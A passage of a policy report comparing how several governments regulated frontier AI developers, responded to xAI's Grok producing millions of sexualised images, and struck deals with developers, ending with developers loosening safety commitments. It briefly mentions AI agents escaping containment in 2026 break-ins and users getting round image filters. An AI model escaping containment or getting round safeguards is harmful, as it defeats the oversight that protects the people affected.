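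This offence would reverse the usual advantage of spending little on safeguards. If two developers' agents caused the same harm, only the developer that had properly tested and monitored its agent would have a defence. HeadTopics adds that companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce the risk of reporting honestly. Neither measure would do much about a company that doesn't monitor its agents and whose victims notice nothing, unless courts decided that reasonable steps include monitoring.

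The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the evaluating: "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair, because the A$30 million institute will have to independently assess models that the world's largest companies spend far more to build. In September Charlton expected to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but by November the government had delayed it to 2027, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Until the bill passes, developers in Australia have no more duties than they had when the government dropped the guardrails.

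### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government believed Japan was behind in using and investing in AI, and wanted to make it the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Act creates a national strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no fine for refusing.

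If a developer's model harms people and the developer ignores Japanese officials, the officials can investigate, give guidance and advice, and publish their findings. To go further, they need to find a breach of another law, such as one on privacy or copyright. Advice and publicity may be enough to sway a Japanese company that deals with the same ministries every year, but are less likely to sway a foreign developer that considers the advice wrong.

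Defenders of this design could say that it passed quickly, left room to learn and did not discourage investment. Japan has so far avoided the usual problem with light laws, which critics say become permanent because politicians can claim to have dealt with the issue. The government began revising its basic plan in June 2026, six months after adopting it, because of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In the draft, it warns of AI-assisted cyber-attacks and links the use of autonomous AI to national strength, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*. The revised plan would give Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, a central part in testing models' cybersecurity capabilities. The institute would seek access to the newest models through developers and foreign governments, Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reported.

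In November government officials showed a working group a draft revision of the Act itself, which would require companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the state. If the measures were inadequate, the state could issue a recommendation and then an order, with penalties for disobeying the order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), contrasts this with the current law, which allows the state only to investigate and advise. The government was still pursuing the plan on 27 November, when Nippon.com published *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

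Japan is loosening other rules at the same time. In January the government planned a bill to let companies collect sensitive personal data, such as medical records, without consent for statistical and other limited purposes. Business groups had asked for this change to speed up AI development. The bill would also take away the profits of companies that misuse large amounts of data, according to The Japan News' *Japan Govt Seeks to Boost AI Development With Looser Data Protection Regulations* (2026). At the end of November, a government council began discussing which other regulations hinder the use of AI and self-driving cars, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. Japan can consistently ease rules on the use of AI while adding duties for the few companies that make the most capable models, but neither "promotion"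 nor "safety" alone describes its policy.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after co-hosting the Seoul summit, and the Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Its stated purposes include protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", according to the translation in CoinGeek's *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). Much of the Act authorises support for research, data centres and start-ups. Its duties apply to high-impact systems, generative AI, and models trained with a very large amount of computing.

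Developers of models in the last group must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for dealing with safety incidents. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials called this the world's first legal safety duty for frontier AI. They were wrong, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which also use a computing threshold, had applied since August 2025.

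The Korean threshold covers far fewer models. When the Act came into force, the ministry believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. The threshold can still be sensible, because developers keep using more computing power and will know in advance where the line is. But it leaves out every model that was already causing concern in early 2026. Like the EU's threshold, it also relies on computing power, which is only a rough measure of danger.

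Enforcement is lighter still. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, so it will not investigate or punish companies until at least January 2027. After that, it must first order a company to correct a violation, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it ignores the order. The Act requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in the country, and one test of size is annual worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). A company with that revenue earns the maximum fine in about 16 minutes, and OpenAI and Google earn it much faster. If they comply, it will be because they fear bad publicity or trouble with the government, or because they would have done the same work anyway.

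CoinGeek quotes Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, as saying that the Act passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". Its labelling rules for generative AI also respond to a more immediate problem. Cho reports that police recorded 3,411 cases of online sexual crime in the year to October 2025, and that more than a third involved deepfakes.

Most Korean critics thought the law too strict. Mok (2026) argues in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* that countries that regulate first cannot learn from others' mistakes. He cites a survey of 101 AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying with the law. He adds that a company may wait up to 60 days for the ministry to decide whether its product counts as high-impact.

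The complaint about unclear definitions is justified. Yonhap's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) lists hiring, loan reviews and medical advice among the uses the rules cover. Yet the ministry told reporters that only fully automated systems counted, and that no service in the country currently qualified. Six months later, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that companies were still complaining about the criteria, while the first amendments to take effect required public bodies to consider AI products first when buying. The unclear definitions hardly affect the safety duty for frontier models, though, because no start-up is likely to train a model that large.

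### The four questions

None of the four governments made a benefit conditional on weaker safeguards. Canada, Australia and Japan have announced more than they have enacted, so this section describes the laws in force on 4 December 2026 separately from the bills and announcements.

| | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the words change? | Yes. Towards economic benefits in 2025, and partly back to safety in 2026 | Yes. Away from mandatory guardrails in 2025, and back to mandatory duties in 2026 | Partly. Promotion throughout, with more about cyber-attacks from June 2026 | Little. The Act combined growth and trust from the start |
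| Did the duties on frontier developers change? | No. The chatbot bill is not known to have passed | No. A bill is due in 2027 | Slightly. They must cooperate, but face no penalty. Stricter duties are in draft | Yes, on paper. The ministry knew of no model that the safety duty covered |
| Did the state's capacity to check them change? | Slightly. More money and some access to OpenAI's protocols, but no legal powers | Slightly. A new institute without legal powers, and a planned regulator | Slightly. Officials can investigate and advise, and the institute is due to test more | Slightly. The institute has a basis in law, but investigations are on hold |
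| Did any developer gain by having lighter safeguards? | None known. OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police, as its competitors could | None known, but a developer that did not look for breaches could avoid the cost of finding them | None known | None known. The maximum fine is too small to remove the savings from weak safeguards |

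## How governments responded to sexual images made with Grok

Postponing a legal duty benefits careless developers, but in January 2026 several governments took action against xAI after people used its chatbot Grok to make millions of sexualised images. Grok had looser rules on such images than its main rivals, so the case tests whether governments punish a developer for lighter safeguards.

### What Grok allowed

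xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025 X added a feature for altering photos of real people. Users could also ask Grok's account to change a picture, and it posted the result for anyone to see. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, describe a flood of requests to undress women and children or put them in sexual positions. The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk, xAI's owner, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from then, Grok produced more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

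Other companies had stricter defaults. OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, although users can get round these blocks, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a German report. By contrast, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, TechSpot reported. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, to gain speed, edginess and market value. Spicy Mode supports her argument about sexual content in general, but doesn't prove that xAI wanted pictures of people who had not consented.

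Grok's images also spread more widely than those of its rivals. Someone who uses an obscure app to make a sexual image of a classmate still has to send it to other people, whereas Grok's account published its images on a large social network. Governments were therefore reacting to both weak safeguards and mass distribution, and it is hard to say how they would have treated the same safeguards in a private app.

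### Three million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok made over 11 days. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65%, or about three million images in all. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives:

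101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 images

Even if the group classified every image correctly, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, because an estimate based on a count as small as 101 can be off by chance.

The New York Times counted only images of women. It ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find images of women and another to identify sexual ones, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two estimates are compatible because the campaign group also counted men and children and covered two more days.

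The best estimate of the number of sexualised images made with Grok is three million, but that figure does not measure how many were illegal. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, and did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Vergnolle overstates the evidence when she writes that Grok made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because that figure is the middle of a range and some of those images may not meet the legal definition. Even so, if only a small fraction of the three million images were illegal, that would still amount to a great many crimes.

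### Blocks and investigations

The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok entirely. A block takes effect at once, and officials do not first have to prove that a company managed its risks badly. It also cuts off people who use the chatbot harmlessly, so governments have a reason to lift it soon. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026), indicates that some bans ended after new safety measures.

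In January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which makes online platforms responsible for dealing with illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But the Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. Ofcom has said it could therefore investigate X, where people shared the images, but not the creation of illegal images in Grok's separate app and website.

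By its 14 October update, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must send the company a provisional view and let it respond before making a final decision. During the investigation, Ofcom found that users who had not been verified as adults could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case.

On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to the Commission's notice, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation concerns whether X properly dealt with the risks from Grok and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions.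 The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

X's past reports seem to weaken its defence. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk assessments, none of which assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She still treated the Commission's case as open on 3 December, more than ten months after it began. The Trump administration has pressed the EU to scale back DSA enforcement. That pressure may have slowed the case, though such cases are often slow anyway.

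### What xAI changed

xAI changed its product much faster than the regulators reached conclusions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Only users who paid for premium features could make images through Grok's X account | Paying users could still ask for sexualised images of real people |
| 14 January | The account was to refuse everyone images of real people in revealing clothing | Leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and sexual content in the separate app and website |
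| By October | People in Britain could no longer make or view pornographic images in the separate service, and its companion chatbots would not hold sexually explicit conversations with them | The restrictions Ofcom described were for British users |

Reports conflict on whether xAI also restricted Grok's separate app and website. Ofcom says xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there soon after the investigation opened. But Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions on X did not extend to the app or website. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent. In June, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that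 Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

The first restriction came before most of the formal investigations, so public anger and the threat of action probably mattered more than any particular legal power. Ofcom later obtained something through negotiation that the law did not clearly require, since Ofcom and the company were still discussing how far the Online Safety Act covered the separate service.

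### A ban in a law meant to simplify

The Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus did not ban "nudification" systems, which make nude images of real people without their consent. The two lead members of the European Parliament also left a ban out of their first draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU split widens over ban on AI nudification apps*.

The Grok affair increased support for an EU ban on sexual deepfakes, which Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were backing by early February. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*, reported doubts about whether lawmakers could legally add a ban to the Omnibus package. On 10 March national governments included it in their negotiating position. The next day the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Next Web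 reports that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the whole Omnibus unless it contained the ban.

That threat was credible because the Omnibus had to take effect before 2 August, so governments and businesses that wanted the delay had reason to avoid a long dispute over a popular ban. A separate law would have had no such deadline. Parliament's version of the ban came from an amendment by the Greens/EFA group, which opposed the simplification but used it to pass a new prohibition. The group's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU* called the Omnibus "de-regulation under the pretext of cutting red tape".

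Lawmakers still had to explain why a simplification law included the ban. In the final text, the European Union said the ban would protect women and children and "bring clarity" to companies about their obligations. Protecting women and children was plainly the real reason, though clarity for companies fits a simplification law better. Eunews reported that Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

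### Who the ban covers

Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or offer in the EU an AI system intended to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They also may not offer a general-purpose system if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users may not use any AI system to make such material.

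If a chatbot regularly complies when people ask it to undress a colleague in a photo, its provider would struggle to call its safeguards adequate. The lawmakers define adequate measures as those that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A developer with weak filters therefore has to catch up with developers that have good ones, and the standard rises as filters improve.

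The ban has the opposite effect from postponing the high-risk duties. Markéta Gregorová, a member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Omnibus, told Soares that the cost for most providers "will be minimal since they already comply with the ban". In the earlier example, developer S, which is strict, would pay almost nothing extra, while developer L, which has lighter safeguards, would have to start spending.

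The ban would still allow much of what people made with Grok. It covers only realistic images that show intimate parts of the body or sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, even if she finds it humiliating, although other laws may protect her. xAI's own rule of 14 January is stricter than the EU's on this point because it prohibits revealing clothing.

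The EU can fine a developer up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a chatbot that produces fake nude images of people. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €2.8 billion, compared with €1.2 billion for breaking the rules on severe risks from frontier models, such as a model helping someone attack a power station.

Enforcement had barely begun by 4 December. National authorities share it with the AI Office, whose powers now extend to AI built into very large platforms such as X. In June only eight member states had named an authority, Soares found, and officials in Luxembourg could not enforce the AI Act until their parliament passed a national law. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps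 starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU a day later.

### Why governments moved faster than on frontier risks

The EU's ban became binding eleven months after the Grok scandal, while Britain failed to introduce a frontier AI bill in more than two years. The usual explanation is that the Grok images had identifiable victims. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can complain to a newspaper or a regulator, but an attack that a future model might carry out has no victims yet.

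That is only part of the explanation. Nudification apps had been spreading for years and already caused scandals, as Köver points out, yet the EU had not banned them. Grok brought the same abuse to a famous platform, where anyone could see it and researchers could count it. Lawmakers also happened to be amending the AI Act through the Omnibus, without which the ban would probably have taken much longer.

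Governments could also see the harm instead of having to predict it, and many of the worst images were already illegal to make or share. The break-ins of summer 2026 had known victims too, so they are a test of how much visible harm mattered. Australia responded quickly, announcing a regulator within two months of learning about the Medicare breach. But it had no bill ready to amend, and officials could not tell developers exactly how to stop agents from escaping, whereas for sexual images they could point to filters that OpenAI and Google already used.

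The difference in the burden on developers may have mattered most. Most developers have little reason to lobby against a ban they already obey. Compulsory testing before release could delay products from every frontier developer, including careful ones, and all of them would complain to ministers hoping for investment.

### The four questions

Lawmakers defended the ban mainly as a safety measure while promoting the rest of the Omnibus as help for business. They were willing to restrict AI to protect people, but the ban is little evidence of how they view the risk of losing control of AI, which they did not have to consider.

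The EU gave frontier developers a new duty that applies to products they already sell, and the power to check developers there grew, on paper. Britain's new offence for models optimised for child sexual abuse would probably not apply to a general chatbot like Grok. The case also exposed a gap in Ofcom's powers over chatbots, and in October that gap still limited what Ofcom could investigate.

xAI gained no known benefit from governments for its lighter safeguards, and it faced temporary blocks, two major investigations and pressure to restrict its product. It may have gained commercially. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, after four days of heavy traffic, though he did not mention the images. No regulator had fined X over the affair by the latest reports, so it's uncertain whether the episode cost xAI more than it earned.

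Governments also kept their other dealings with xAI separate from their response to the images. While the Commission was investigating X under the DSA, xAI was a signatory to the safety chapter of the Commission's code for frontier models. In Britain, ministers would not say whether xAI was giving AISI early access to its models. Neither the EU nor the British investigation by itself bars xAI from public contracts, so a government department could still buy Grok while a regulator considered fining X.

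## Government contracts, partnerships and investment deals

A government can favour a developer without passing or postponing a law, by giving it money, public contracts, data, a site for a data centre, or help in dealing with another government. Any direct reward for lighter safeguards should therefore appear in such deals.

### Three agreements with developers

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an agreement on 13 February 2025, the day before Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) describes plans to explore how Anthropic's tools could help people use government services online. Five months later Britain reached a similar agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Australia signed an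 agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, four months after dropping its plan for mandatory guardrails (Australian Government, 2026).

| | UK and Anthropic | UK and OpenAI | Australia and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government offers | Joint work on public services, and possibly on science using British data | Help finding uses for AI in government and business, and possibly a part in AI Growth Zones (areas meant for data centres) | Talks on energy and infrastructure, and on using AI in the public service |
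| What the developer offers | AI tools, support for start-ups and universities, and figures on how people use its models | Work on infrastructure, and possibly training and resources for start-ups | Figures on AI's economic effects, support for training and start-ups, and data centres that meet the government's expectations |
| Legally binding? | No | No | No |
| Safeguards or testing | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | Joint work on security risks, which may include more information for AISI and the development of safeguards | Technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
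| Later public contracts | Left open | Left open | No preferential treatment in contracts, grants or regulation |

None of the three agreements commits a government to pay anything, or requires a developer to submit a model for testing or to keep or give up any particular safeguard. Australia explicitly ruled out preferential treatment, while Britain only left later purchasing decisions open.

The clauses on research with AISI are weaker than they look. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from AISI in September 2026. This did not break the agreement, which covers joint research but doesn't mention tests before release.

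Developers S and L, the strict and light companies from the earlier example, could both sign an agreement like Britain's. S would lose nothing, because it already works with AISI. L would have to promise some cooperation, but it could keep its safeguards as weak as before. The agreements therefore slightly favour developers that are open to testing, but they set no minimum standard. Anthropic and OpenAI were both already working with AISI when they signed. Ministers may have preferred cooperative companies, but these two also make some of the most popular models, which would be enough reason for a government to work with them.

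### From agreement to contract

DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and test an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will first help people find work and training. Anthropic describes the project as building on the 2025 agreement, which may have given the company an advantage even though it included no promise of a contract.

Anthropic also advertises the project as putting safety first. Its description doesn't show whether L could have won the same work, which depends on how DSIT compared the bidders and what it wrote into the contract. An assistant for jobseekers also needs different safeguards, because it has to give accurate answers and protect personal data. DSIT could require both without checking whether the underlying model can break into a power station, so even a strict public contract may do nothing to strengthen the safeguards that matter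 most for frontier models.

Governments could also reward developers indirectly. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators will be more inclined to favour OpenAI in policy decisions if it can make them dependent on its tools. Any large supplier could benefit in this way, whatever its safeguards. But if dependence made ministers reluctant to impose safety duties, L would save more than S, for the same reason that L gains more from a postponed law. There is no evidence that this has happened in Britain, where the frontier AI bill was already late before either company signed its agreement.

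Britain does depend on American technology, though. In *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, examined £19.2 billion of spending with the public sector's 150 largest technology suppliers. It found that 42% went to companies with British headquarters. The share fell to 15%, or about £2.9 billion, when it excluded resellers of foreign products, as well as companies with foreign owners or mostly foreign staff.

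IPPR wants the government to buy technology as a single customer and include a right to switch suppliers in its contracts, to protect Britain from decisions made in Washington. The right to switch would also be useful for safety, because it would help departments leave a supplier whose safeguards had got worse. Leaving would probably still be impossible for a department that had built its services around a single model.

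### Britain courts Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department stopped its contract with Anthropic and declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. A judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting. Like the imaginary ministry in the earlier example, the US government had made a contract depend on the supplier dropping a limit on use.

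British officials saw an opportunity, and DSIT drew up proposals for Anthropic that ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing, in which the company would sell shares in London as well as the United States. The prime minister's office supported the effort. According to The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*, these details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, and neither DSIT nor Anthropic immediately responded to Reuters. Kyle, by then business secretary, said on the record that he wanted many fast-growing companies, including Anthropic, to invest more in Britain.

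So a government outside the United States courted a developer that had just lost business by keeping a restriction. This is limited evidence that Britain rewards such restrictions. If the developer had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it would have kept its contract and had less reason to look abroad, so a British offer would have been less likely to succeed. But nothing suggests that Britain would have turned it away. Britain also welcomed OpenAI, which had committed itself to making London its largest research hub outside the United States and had no such dispute with the Pentagon.

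The wish for investment explains almost everything British officials did. London's stock exchange has few large technology companies, and one person familiar with the proposals called a dual listing "the dream". The best evidence of another motive is a letter from London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, who told Amodei that the city offered an environment "in which this kind of AI can flourish", but Khan doesn't award DSIT's contracts. The episode shows that Anthropic's refusal didn't count against it in London. Britain gave up little by welcoming the company, since it is not known to have asked for the uses that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

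The courting may also have achieved little. By 18 April, Anthropic was planning London offices for 800 people, according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (2026). It then had about 200 employees in Britain. But the plan became public just two weeks after the Financial Times story, and before the late May visit at which Amodei was due to hear the government's proposals, so the company had probably already decided to expand.

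Later money came from ordinary business. Koopman (2026) reported in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* that the British company Nscale was in talks with Anthropic in October on a second $45 billion computing deal. Anthropic would be the customer, and a data-centre company earns the same amount whether or not its customer is careful.

In June 2026, after the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, reported that White House officials gave the request "zero chance". Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, treated the refusal as a sign of how much Britain depends on American AI. An exemption would have let Anthropic serve British customers, so the request counts as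 diplomatic help for a developer. But Britain wanted the models because they were the most capable available, and it would have been unlikely to make the same effort for a safer but less capable one.

The British government launched a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 and plans another £140 million to build domestic capabilities. The aim is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, so companies benefit mainly from being British, whatever their safeguards.

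### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain signed its largest technology agreement of this period with the American government on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the data-centre company CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside the agreement, mostly in AI infrastructure.

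On AI, the governments intended to promote their exports of chips, data centres and models, and to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They also wanted AISI and its American counterpart to exchange staff and find better ways to measure what models can do. They supported "the highest standards of safety" in the part on nuclear energy, but in the part on AI they wrote about "secure" innovation and didn't use the word "safety".

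Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could shape British law and regulation for years. Its wording on policy frameworks is too vague to forbid anything, and the governments stated that the deal created no legal obligations and committed no funds, so Britain could still pass a frontier AI law without breaking it. At most, a minister who didn't want such a law could probably cite the deal as a reason to wait.

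Nothing in the text makes a benefit depend on a developer's safeguards. S and L could both export models under it and invest in British data centres. The only part about testing is the link between the two institutes, which puts no condition on companies.

The governments had agreed that the technology deal would start only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal from May 2025. In December the United States suspended the technology deal. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that Britain had to make more progress in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*.

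News outlets gave different accounts of the American complaint. The Financial Times reported frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal’ with US hits rocky ground*, which drew on the New York Times, cited Britain's digital services tax and its Online Safety Act. Nobody reported a complaint about safety duties for frontier models, but Britain had no such duties.

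In February 2026 officials cautiously resumed talks on nuclear energy and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts of the deal were not moving, though the only available source for this is RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of the same Financial Times article. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial. By then some companies, including OpenAI, had abandoned their investment pledges.

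### What American trade demands could change

Trade talks could limit British rules even if the Tech Prosperity Deal isn't binding, because the United States can threaten tariffs and Britain can drop a rule to avoid them. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, listed weakening the AI Act and the EU's rules for online platforms among Trump's apparent demands of Europe. It thought Britain had made concessions on many such points to get the May 2025 trade deal, for example by deciding not to follow the EU's approach. That example is weak for AI, because Britain had chosen lighter rules in 2022, when Trump was out of office.

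The clearest pressure has been over the digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised £808 million in 2024–25. When Trump threatened a "big tariff" in April 2026, Downing Street said its position was unchanged, according to Common Dreams' *Despite 'Big Tariff' Threat From Trump, UK Urged to 'Raise, Not Abolish'*. By August, after Trump had raised the threat to a 100% tariff, the government was willing to reconsider the tax, Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. The concession was smaller than it sounds because Britain had already agreed in 2021 to replace the tax with a global system.

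Nick Dearden, who runs the campaign group Global Justice Now, argued that the technology pact had given Trump "an ongoing vehicle to bully the British government". The pact did give Washington something to suspend, but it contained no money or obligations, so Britain had little to lose from the suspension. Trump could also have threatened tariffs without the pact.

Scrapping the tax wouldn't reward lighter safeguards. Two search companies with the same British revenue pay the same tax whatever their safeguards, and a company such as Anthropic, which runs neither a social network nor a marketplace, may pay none. But weakening the Online Safety Act could help the owner of a chatbot with unusually loose rules, because Ofcom is using the Act to investigate X over the Grok images. As of October, the two governments had not agreed on online safety, and Ofcom's case was still open.

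Industry has asked for changes that could matter more. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, proposes a US–UK agreement under which regulators would base fines on a company's domestic turnover instead of its worldwide turnover. For a company that earns £2 billion of its £50 billion turnover in Britain, a maximum fine of 10% would fall from £5 billion to £200 million. This would benefit L a great deal, but not S if it was never going to break the rules. The blog also asks governments to weigh the harm to innovation before they proceed with new digital rules, which could delay safety duties as well as bad rules.

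Trade agreements can also restrict what regulators may inspect. Many recent ones bar governments from demanding a program's source code as a condition of its sale. These clauses protect companies from theft and forced transfers of technology, but an Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), warned that they also hinder audits that require officials to see the code.

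*How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) explains that the agreement bars India from demanding source code before a product goes on sale, with exceptions for investigations, inspections and court cases. Kushe argues that these exceptions mostly help once officials already suspect a problem. They don't clearly allow routine checks before release, when a regulator could still prevent harm. India's agreement with Britain explicitly leaves room to hold algorithms to account, so British negotiators have accepted better terms before and could ask the United States for them.

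Such a clause would probably hinder AISI less than it would hinder an auditor of lending software, because AISI mostly tests models by giving them tasks, which doesn't require the source code. But a future regulator might want to inspect the software that keeps agents inside their test environments, and a ban on demanding code could then protect a developer with poor containment. The Tech Prosperity Deal contains no such clause.

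### The four questions

Ministers described all of these deals in terms of growth, though each agreement with a developer also included a sentence or two on security risks. The Tech Prosperity Deal put the most emphasis on innovation.

No deal changed the legal duties of frontier developers, though the trade talks might have discouraged Britain from creating new duties. Ministers had already delayed their AI bill to align with the Trump administration, but the delay is better evidence that they wanted to please Washington than that they traded the bill for something specific.

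The agreements helped the British and Australian institutes get information through cooperation but gave them no right to it. AISI's brief loss of access in September 2026 showed that cooperation did little to secure access when the American government objected.

None of the published deals required a developer to lift a restriction, and the known case of a government demanding this is American. Most of the deals neither rewarded nor penalised safeguards, while the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI slightly favoured developers that work with testers. But these deals involve only two governments, and the terms that would matter most are the least likely to be public. British officials and OpenAI named defence and security among the areas where they might work together. If a government outside the United States asked a developer to drop a limit on surveillance or weapons, the request would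 probably come in a defence contract, where secrecy is normal. A developer that agreed would have little reason to announce it, so the public might only learn of the request if a company openly refused, as Anthropic did in the American case.

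## Whether developers loosened their safeguards in response

If governments reward lighter safeguards, developers can be expected to loosen theirs, as developer S could do to save 40 million in the earlier example. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Google released a model before publishing its safety report, OpenAI added an exception to its safety rules, and Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause. All three companies are American, so the US government's influence on them is hard to separate from that of other governments.

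### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

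The same update, from April 2025, added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

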